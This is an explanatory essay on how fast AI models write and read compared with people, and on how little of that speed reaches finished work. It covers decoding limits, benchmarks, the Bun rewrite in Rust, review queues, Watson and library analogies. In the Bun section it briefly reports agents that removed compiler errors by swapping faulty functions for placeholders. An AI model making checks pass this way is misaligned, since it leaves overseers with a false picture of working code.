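Every pass needs the weights, which sit in memory next to the processors. When a model writes for a single user, moving the weights from memory to the processors takes far longer than calculating with them. The writing speed therefore can't exceed a limit set by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that the processors can read per second:

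tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and the network selects a few of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the processors read 49 billion bytes per token. Eight NVIDIA H100 chips have a combined bandwidth of 26.8 trillion bytes a second, according to NVIDIA, so they could do this at most 547 times a second. They couldn't hold the whole model, though, so a real server would need more chips or newer ones.

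In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 81 to 86 tokens a second, about 15% of this ceiling. The formula leaves out the time the chips spend doing arithmetic, reading the key-value cache and passing results to one another. Providers also rarely give a whole server to one user.

The limit on reading speed is much higher. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 98 billion operations per token for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By NVIDIA's figures, eight H100s can do about 16 quadrillion such operations a second with one-byte numbers, enough to read roughly 160,000 tokens. During prefill, the chips can come closer to that limit because they fetch each weight once and use it for many tokens. During decoding for one user, they would use about a third of 1% of their arithmetic capacity, even at the full 547 tokens a second.

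### Sharing the chips and speeding up the writing

Providers use the idle capacity by batching, or processing many users' requests in the same pass. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the chips fetch the weights once for each pass and produce a token for every user in the batch.

Batching slows each user's answer in a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens need different experts and the chips have to read more of the model. A batch large enough to need all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's experts would make the chips read all 1.6 trillion bytes, which takes 0.06 seconds in the example above. No user could then get more than about 17 tokens a second. But 1,000 users would together get up to 17,000, about 30 times what a single user could get from the same chips. Providers choose how large to make their batches, trading speed for each user against a lower price per token.

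Speculative decoding, the technique in the corrected question from Humanity's Last Exam, speeds up the answer itself. A small model quickly writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, since checking text that already exists can happen in parallel, like reading a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one of its own. If each drafted token has an independent probability a of passing the check, and the draft is k tokens long, one pass produces on average:

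tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The gain is largest for predictable text, such as routine computer code. A bad draft wastes some computing but doesn't lower the quality of the answer, because the large model keeps or rejects each token based on its own probabilities.

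Better software also makes models faster. The vLLM project, which develops software for running models, reports that rewriting one component cut the time per token by up to 17% in contexts of 128,000 tokens.

A chip designer can raise the bandwidth directly by putting memory on the processor itself. The processor can read this memory much faster, but it holds so little that a large model needs many chips. Other improvements mainly lower the price. NVIDIA claims that one of its newest systems runs up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt of power as its previous generation of chips, called Hopper. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a job in many steps.)

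NVIDIA bases the claim on a test by Artificial Analysis, which also reports that the new chips are well ahead. But the comparison may overstate their lead. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers tuned the software for the new systems, while the testers set it up for the older H200 chip and for a rival from AMD, and they warn that those two may have more room for improvement.

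### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis tests the speed of publicly available models. In its list from early November 2026, the three developers with the most capable models offered similar speeds. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 89 tokens a second, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 94 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 67, each at its highest effort setting. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 English words a second, or 4,500 a minute.

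Some models are much faster. Celeris-1 reached 1,581 tokens a second and Mercury 2.5 reached 1,178, but Artificial Analysis gave neither a score on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests of ability. The fastest model with a score was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which wrote 428 tokens a second and scored 14, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 60. Among the stronger models, a higher score does not always mean slower writing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 55 and wrote 139 tokens a second, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and wrote only 30.

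The figures also change from week to week. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second within days of its release in September and at 67 two months later. The weights may have been the same both times, since a provider can raise the speed by adding chips or putting fewer users in each batch.

### Human reading, speaking and typing

In a 2018 study by Vivek Dhakal and colleagues, 168,000 volunteers copying sentences in an online typing test averaged 52 words a minute. People who seek out a typing test are probably faster than most, so 40 to 50 is a reasonable guess for an ordinary computer user. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 as the recommended rate for narrating an instructional presentation, close to the 150 usually given for speech. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that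 people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute.

| Activity | Words per minute | Lead of a model writing 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | 52 | 87 times |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 38 times |
| Narrating | 160 | 28 times |
| Reading silently | 238 | 19 times |

The last row shows that models write much faster than people read. Someone who reads 238 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second, so a model that writes 20 tokens a second is already four times as fast. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens a second helps only if the reader is skimming or another program will use the text.

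Models also read much faster than people, although published tests rarely isolate reading speed. The requests that coding agents send in Artificial Analysis' hardware test average about 27,000 tokens, or 20,000 words, which would take a person 85 minutes to read. At the slowest of the test's three service levels, the hardware has to start producing a reply within ten seconds for 95% of requests. However, most of a long request repeats earlier steps of the same job, and the chips reuse the results already stored in the key-value cache instead of processing that text again.

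### Waiting for the answer

Frontier models usually think before they answer, and most developers hide the tokens a model writes while thinking. Users wait for these tokens and may pay for them, but cannot read them. The speeds above do not include this wait. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 94 tokens a second once its answer began, but at its highest effort setting it took 627 seconds to begin answering.

The next table uses the times from early November, which correspond to an answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words. The last column divides the word count by the total time, including the wait.

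| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index | Tokens per second while answering | Seconds before the answer | Words per minute, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 89 | 152 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | 94 | 627 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | 67 | 348 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | 50 | 2.6 | 1,797 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | 78 | 11 | 1,293 |

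At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 takes longer to deliver a short answer than Dhakal's average volunteer would take to type it. If the model wrote its hidden tokens at the same 94 tokens a second, it produced nearly 59,000 of them, or 118 for every token of the answer. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the wait also includes reading the prompt and queuing for chips. At its lowest setting, the model is 36 times as fast but scores 24 points lower.

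The last column depends heavily on the length of the answer. If Claude Opus 5.5 thought for the same 627 seconds and then wrote 5,000 words, its rate would be 430 words a minute. The waits also vary between tests. In a late November edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the wait had fallen to 337 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 and to 69 seconds for Gemini 4 Carbon. Such large drops in three weeks may reflect different test questions or less crowded servers rather than faster thinking. The newest leader, Claude Fable 5.2, took 198 seconds to start answering at its highest setting.

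The comparison favors the typists, because they were copying sentences that someone else had written. A person who first has to work out a difficult answer will write far fewer than 52 words a minute. The model's rate of 4,500 words a minute applies only to the last few seconds of a request that can take ten minutes, and it doesn't measure how much time a model saves on a whole piece of work.

### Ten bits a second

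Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, measured human speed in bits rather than words per minute so that they could compare a typist with a chess player or a racing driver. They concluded that people process about 10 bits a second in almost everything they do. Hinton gave Bartlett the same figure for conversation.

The method is to count the different outcomes a person could bring about in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, hitting a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. An advanced typist strikes ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Meister gave a simpler explanation in an interview with The Transmitter: a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters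 in the next second, and choosing one of them takes 10 bits.

Other activities gave similar results:

- Narration at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second.
- A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in about 12 bits a second.
- The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards needed 12.74 seconds for 226 bits, or 18 bits a second.
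- A professional player of the video game *StarCraft* manages about 10 bits a second.

*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a later experiment not about this theory, measured between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a computer mouse. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister admit they can't explain why so little of this reaches behaviour.

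A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second, using the same conversion as for the typist. That is more than 37 times the typist's rate. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting produces only 3 bits a second when the wait is included.

Zheng and Meister's own table includes rates well above 10 bits a second, with 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and puts the slow, one-step-at-a-time part of human thought at tens of bits a second. The two figures for speech, 13 and 39, probably differ because they account for different amounts of context. A listener who remembers the whole conversation can predict the next syllable better than one who knows only the syllable before it, so the syllable carries less information for that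 listener. A higher figure wouldn't reduce the model's lead, because it would apply equally to the model's words.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out what people do unconsciously. He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that posture alone requires about 465 bits a second if each of 14 major joint groups can take ten positions and the brain sets them ten times a second.

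This calculation wrongly treats every joint position as equally likely and independent of the others. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake with the typist, whose letters they don't treat as random. When someone walks, the knee and hip move together, and their position now largely determines their position a tenth of a second later. The true rate for posture must therefore be far below 465, though nobody in this exchange has measured it.

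People may also think faster than they can express themselves. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because he finds communicating through his fingers too slow. They predict that his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, no faster than he could over a telephone. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, broadly agrees that implants will run into such a limit but points out that the existing estimates all come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang treats the rate of that stream as an open empirical question.

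The 10 bits are therefore best understood as the rate at which people make choices that affect the result of a conscious task. They are a poor measure of how much work the brain does to make each choice. For example, Jiang notes that turning one face of a Rubik's cube is a single decision but takes precise control of many muscles. The bit count of a model's output leaves out even more work, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about 98 billion operations to produce a token that carries less than 4 bits.

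### One fast stream and many copies

People seem able to pursue only one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, and that a guest at a party can follow only one conversation at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once.

A model also writes a single answer sequentially, but many copies of the same weights can run at once, each with its own conversation. "Superhuman speed" can therefore mean the rate of one copy or the total for all of them, and one can rise while the other falls.

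Artificial Analysis designed AA-AgentPerf, the test behind NVIDIA's claim, to measure this trade-off. It replays recordings of coding agents that fixed problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. The testers double the number of agents until the chips can no longer meet the required speed, then search for the exact maximum. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they repeat the search at three speeds. Three quarters of the requests have to receive at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, and 95% have to start receiving output within ten, five or three seconds, respectively. Artificial Analysis finds that adding agents raises the chips' total output but slows down each agent.

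At the lowest of these speeds, 1,000 copies would together write 900,000 words a minute, or 900 each. A 9,000-word report in which every paragraph builds on the one before would still take ten minutes, because the copies couldn't write its paragraphs at the same time. Extra copies save time only if the work divides into parts that don't depend on one another, such as 1,000 separate letters.

The total for a thousand copies should also be compared with the total for a thousand people. A thousand of Dhakal's typists would produce 52,000 words a minute. The copies would produce 17 times as much, the same ratio as between one copy and one typist. The advantage of copies is that an operator with enough chips can start another thousand at once, all with the same knowledge, whereas an employer would have to find and train a thousand more people.

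Decoding speed is often not the main source of delay for agents. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, the median output is only about 150 tokens per request, because agents mostly write short commands and small changes to a program. At the lowest speed, writing 150 tokens takes 7.5 seconds, and the permitted wait before the first token is ten seconds. At the highest speed, writing takes 0.8 seconds and the permitted wait is three seconds, so an agent can spend more than three times as long waiting for a reply to begin as receiving it.

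## Whether faster text means faster finished work

Faster decoding shortens only the time a model spends producing text. The user still has to plan the work, wait for other software, discard failed attempts and check the result. The time it takes to get a result that somebody is willing to use can therefore fall much less than the writing time.

### A limit on the overall gain

Computer designers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole task gains when only one part of it gets faster. If writing takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then:

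overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If writing takes up 30% of the time a job takes, then even instant writing would make the whole job at most 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% would still take as long as before. A model that writes 87 times as fast as an average typist already makes the job 1.42 times as fast, so making the model ten times faster again would change almost nothing.

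The formula applies only if the rest of the job stays the same. A model that also plans or runs tests can shorten more of the job, which raises p. But a model can also add work, because somebody has to read its drafts and reject the bad ones. Take a ten-hour job with three hours of writing. The model writes a draft in minutes, each draft takes an hour to check, and half of them fail. The job needs two drafts on average, so two hours of checking replace three hours of writing, and the job is about 1.1 times as fast. If each check took an hour and a half, the gain would disappear.

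### What time horizons measure

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR tracks how difficult a task AI agents can complete, mostly in software. It measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs, though many people mistake the figures for the agents' own working times. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The agent itself might finish such a task in 20 minutes.

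METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents often write a program in one go instead of revising it repeatedly, and they look up fewer things. Many also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent. "Several times" is a rough figure, but it is far below the 87-fold lead in writing speed.

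The time an agent takes per attempt doesn't account for failures. If an agent takes a quarter of a person's time and succeeds on half its attempts, and a person has to redo the failures from scratch, the average job takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of the original time. That is 1.33 times as fast, not counting the time spent finding out which attempts failed.

The human times are probably also too long, at least for comparison with staff who know the project. The people METR hires have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project when they start each task. An employee who already knows the code would finish sooner, which would shrink the agent's lead.

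METR (2026) explains that to turn a time horizon into a speed-up, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. A longer horizon may save less labour than it seems to, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

A full METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs, which should take around a day. In practice, it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and human reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

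### Operating a screen

Agents do much worse when they use websites and desktop programs through the screen, as a person does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons on two tests of this, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. The software horizon was about 100 minutes at the time, which puts the horizon for screen work at one to two and a half minutes. Poor perception was one cause. Horizons for screen work were growing about as fast as those for software, so agents in late 2026 can presumably handle much longer tasks on screen, though the relative gap between the two may be just as large.

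These results show that agents failed at screen tasks that people find quick, but not how long the agents took. An agent is likely to be slow, though, if it sends the model a new request for every click and has to wait for each reply. At the slowest service level in Artificial Analysis' hardware test, a typical reply could take 17.5 seconds to arrive in full. Twenty clicks would then take nearly six minutes, compared with 40 seconds for a person, who can glance at a page and click in about two seconds. Even at the fastest level, the agent could need 76 seconds. An agent can avoid much of this delay by planning several clicks in one request, or by sending commands directly to the program instead of using the screen.

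### The Bun port

Models do much better at porting, which means rewriting an existing program in another programming language. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes porting it to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. After 11 days, in May 2026, the new version passed all of Bun's tests and he merged it into the main code.

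Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the port 33 times as fast in calendar time. Both the account and the estimate are his own, and he isn't a neutral observer because he works at Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public.

According to Amdahl's law, a 33-fold gain is possible only if the parts that still ran at human speed had made up no more than 3% of the original job. A port comes unusually close to this because few other jobs start with such a complete description of the right result. The old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million individual checks that worked equally well for either language, so the agents could find many of their mistakes without asking anyone.

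Even here, writing the code was a small part of the work. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, fast enough to match the length of the Zig version in seven hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, and the copies then spent about 12 hours fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling into a program that could run. Much of the remaining time went on tests. Two days after the first full round of automated tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and the Linux version took another day and a half to pass completely. If the writing had taken no time, the port would still have taken nine days instead of 11, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

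Failed attempts and slow tools account for some of the rest. About two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Later, copies removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. One slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

Judging by his token counts, the agents seem to have spent little of the time writing. They produced 690 million tokens before the merge. If 64 copies ran for the full 11 days, each averaged 11 tokens a second, about a ninth of the speed of a model that writes 100 tokens a second. That is also nearly 700 tokens for every line added in the final change. A line of code usually takes only around ten, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews, commands and code that later copies replaced.

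The size of the gain also depends on when the port counts as finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to the new version on 17 June, 45 days after the work began. By that measure, the port took about an eighth of the estimated year. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files in it, which supports Sumner's claim that the port was in real use. But 77 days after the work began, Bun's latest full release was still the Zig version, and other users could get the Rust version only as a preview. Comparisons using these later dates include the agents' time for trials and repairs but not the engineers', who would also have needed it after their year of work. By early July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults introduced by the port.

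### More code, and a queue for review

Most programming has no finished original to copy, and colleagues have to judge whether each change is right. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which others can review before merging them into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

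The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

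A developer can finish more pull requests a month even while each takes longer, by working on several at once, and that seems to have happened here. Among changes of similar size by the same person in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored took 22% longer from the first saved code to the final decision. The coding phase was about 3% shorter, but the time from the first human review to the decision was 20% longer. The comparison may overstate how much AI slows changes down if developers used it for the harder ones.

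Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled across the company while the number of human reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on the faults that customers encountered.

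The company was also well suited to AI tools, because developers could use them without limit and much of its code was recent. Adopting the tools raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why earlier studies reached conflicting results. He and his colleagues cite experiments in which AI made developers 21 to 56% faster at isolated tasks, and another in which it made experienced developers 19% slower on mature open-source projects.

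Work can finish sooner when people check it less. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), pull requests that people made with AI closed faster than others, but 79% of the merged AI-assisted ones had no review or comment from anyone except the submitter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI code more than how reviewers treat it.

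### From lines of code to software in use

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that he hears of programmers doing in minutes what used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of such gains reaches users, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The next table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

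| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of software development combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate how easily AI output can replace that effort, on a scale where zero means not at all, and get 0.25. With a value this low, even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount, because people still have to review the code and prepare each release.

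Amdahl's law gives a similar result. If writing became 17.3 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as fast, writing must originally have made up about a quarter of the work behind a release. This is only a rough check, since AI may use more lines for the same function, and each release may now contain more.

Some of the gain disappears even after software is released. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract customers.

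## Search engines and encyclopedias as earlier cases of breadth

Machines had superhuman breadth before language models existed. English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles and roughly 5 billion words, which would take someone who reads 30,000 words a day about 450 years. Wikipedia has editions in over 300 languages, while Bengio credits the leading models with 200. Google says its search index covers hundreds of billions of web pages. Most people don't call Wikipedia or Google's search index a superhuman intelligence. If they are right, holding more facts than any person isn't enough to make a language model one either.

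These totals are as rough as the polyglots'. The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about 6 million articles, but a computer program wrote most of them. A search index includes many pages that repeat one another or contain no facts.

The argument also leaves open whether models have something besides breadth. An encyclopedia doesn't answer questions the way a model does, because the reader has to find the right article and read it. A closer precedent would be a machine that answers questions directly.

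### Watson

IBM built a machine called Watson to compete on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, describes watching it beat two human champions at IBM's laboratory on 14 January 2011, a month before the contest aired.

*Jeopardy!* requires broad knowledge. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) sorted 20,000 clues by the kind of answer required, such as a chess manoeuvre. They found 2,500 kinds, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Winners of past games had typically been first to the buzzer on 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, later one of Watson's two opponents, averaged 62% of clues buzzed first and 92% of those right during a run of 74 wins. IBM spent four weeks adapting its existing question-answering system to the game, but the system got only 13% of the clues right.

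Watson had no internet connection during the game, because its opponents had none, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011). IBM had loaded it with text beforehand. For each clue, Watson ran many searches of that text and listed possible answers. It then gathered evidence for each answer, and various scoring programs rated the evidence. In its slides, IBM Research (2010) mentioned hundreds of possible answers, thousands of pieces of evidence and hundreds of thousands of scores. A formula with weights that IBM had trained on 25,000 old clues combined the scores into a probability that each answer was right. One clue could take two hours on a single processor core, so IBM Research spread the work over about 3,000 cores and cut the time to about two seconds.

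Watson could also split a clue into parts when its facts were unlikely to appear together in any document. The answer to one clue was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. The program could first look for the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then for the one farthest north.

On most *Jeopardy!* clues, a wrong answer loses as much money as a right answer earns, and AA-Omniscience's net score follows the same rule. Watson therefore had to estimate how likely its answers were to be correct, and it pressed the buzzer only if its best answer's probability passed a threshold.

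Watson's televised Jeopardy! win is weaker evidence than it looked. Ferrucci and colleagues warned beforehand that a few games are a poor measure of how well a system answers questions, since betting and buzzer speed also affect the result. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound.

IBM then tried to sell the technology to hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before it reached clinical use. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York supplied the training cases for another product, Watson for Oncology, and many of the patients in those cases were invented. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of that product's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.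 In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

A quiz clue has a short answer that somebody has usually written down. The best treatment for a particular patient depends on her other illnesses and what her doctors have already tried, so it may not be written down anywhere. Watson's failure in hospitals suggests that its recall didn't make it competent to handle such cases. That failure is weaker evidence about current language models, which work differently.

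### Models as libraries

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, argues in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that people confuse knowledge with intelligence, which he defines as doing more with less. He gives the example of a student who looks up the answers during an exam. Full marks would show that she had access to the answers, and nobody would take them as a sign of intelligence.

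In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) compare language models to pocket calculators. Calculating machines have outdone people at arithmetic for over a century, but they can't adapt one of their methods to a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and still explain a great deal with a few ideas. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues expect models to surpass people in many abilities, as calculators do in arithmetic, without this making the models intelligent.

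The comparison with the student works well for a model that takes a contaminated test, but less well when a model without web access gets a new question, because it has nothing to look up. Krakauer and colleagues accept that there is some evidence of models handling unfamiliar tasks. In one case, a model trained on language predicted how series of numbers would continue, without further training. Their definition of intelligence also concerns how a system reaches an answer. If two systems solved the same new problems but one needed far more training text, they would differ in intelligence, even though a user would find them equally capable.

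Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, compares language models to library card catalogues. Both connect a reader with what other people have written. In his blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he calls models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He denies that they reason, plan or have goals.

In his talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes models as information retrieval "and synthesis". Researchers with access to a model and its training data can estimate how much each document influenced a given response, and one of his slides links a response to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. But Shalizi says that a model can't memorise everything and that it writes things it could never have memorised. He thinks it does this by learning formulas, the templates and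 conventions that recur in human writing. Scientific papers and folk tales follow formulas too, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

Learning formulas could also explain some false answers. Shalizi says one generated text is "all wrong about me" but "100% right about a lot of people like me". The model had apparently learned what is usually true of people with his career, but not the facts about him. A reader who looks up an author missing from a card catalogue finds no entry, rather than a false one assembled from the entries for similar authors.

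Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for an individual's ability and "intellect" for the results that a society stores and passes on. The alphabet is part of intellect because millions of people who lacked the intelligence to invent it have learned it, though Barzun says Charlemagne never did. In Shalizi's view, models give people access to at least the part of intellect that is online.

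Shalizi concedes an important difference between models and a catalogue when he adds synthesis, since a catalogue can't produce an argument that none of its books contains. His denial that models plan is also harder to defend after cases like the Bun port, although he could reply that the old program supplied the plan. A more testable claim in his talk is that models often learn shortcuts that fail on inputs unlike their training text.

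Shalizi developed the card-catalogue comparison from an idea by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, even though none of them understands the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Underwood, a literary scholar, considers this view more positive than dismissing models as "parrots".

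Farrell and colleagues distinguish models from Wikipedia, though people sometimes cite their view as equating the two. They write that library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia only summarise information, while models can also reorganise it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. They think models might even reveal patterns that no individual has noticed, though this may not lead to discoveries.

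A social technology can still be superhuman. In a footnote to his blog post, Shalizi grants that markets and bureaucracies accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. He adds that if models do too, he has no idea what those feats might be.

Farrell and colleagues blame hallucinations on models having "no conception of truth and falsity". That is hard to reconcile with models that can predict fairly well which of their own answers are right, as GPT-4 could before post-training. Farrell and colleagues mainly object to the idea of models as agents with aims of their own, which *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls a category error. But a model could solve problems that no library can without being such an agent.

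### Block's lookup machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation only by looking up its replies. Its designers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would talk as sensibly as its designers.

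Block concluded that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, because it also matters how a machine produces its replies. By the same reasoning, a perfect test score would mean little if the machine had a list of all possible questions with their answers.

A language model can't work like Block's machine, because the list of conversations would be far too long to store. Two people taking turns at 40 words a minute type about 13,000 characters in an hour. If each character carries one bit, as Zheng and Meister assume for English, there are about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ such conversations. That number has more than 3,900 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store only around 150 million of these conversations.

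The model must therefore compute most of its replies from something much more compact than a list. That could be a real grasp of the subject or a set of Shalizi's formulas. Block's argument requires only that his machine be possible in principle, so the machine's impracticality doesn't refute him. But it makes lookup a poor explanation of how a model handles a long conversation.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

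A model can also write its own encyclopedia, which allows a more direct comparison with Wikipedia. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models do this without web access. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked the terms that deserved their own articles. Software removed duplicates and unsuitable terms, and the model then wrote articles on the remaining terms, marked more, and repeated the process. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Further articles on selected topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

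GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words in the part of the corpus that Saeed and Razniewski measured. The reader of Wikipedia described above would need about 80 years to read a million articles of that length. Generating the articles cost around $3,500.

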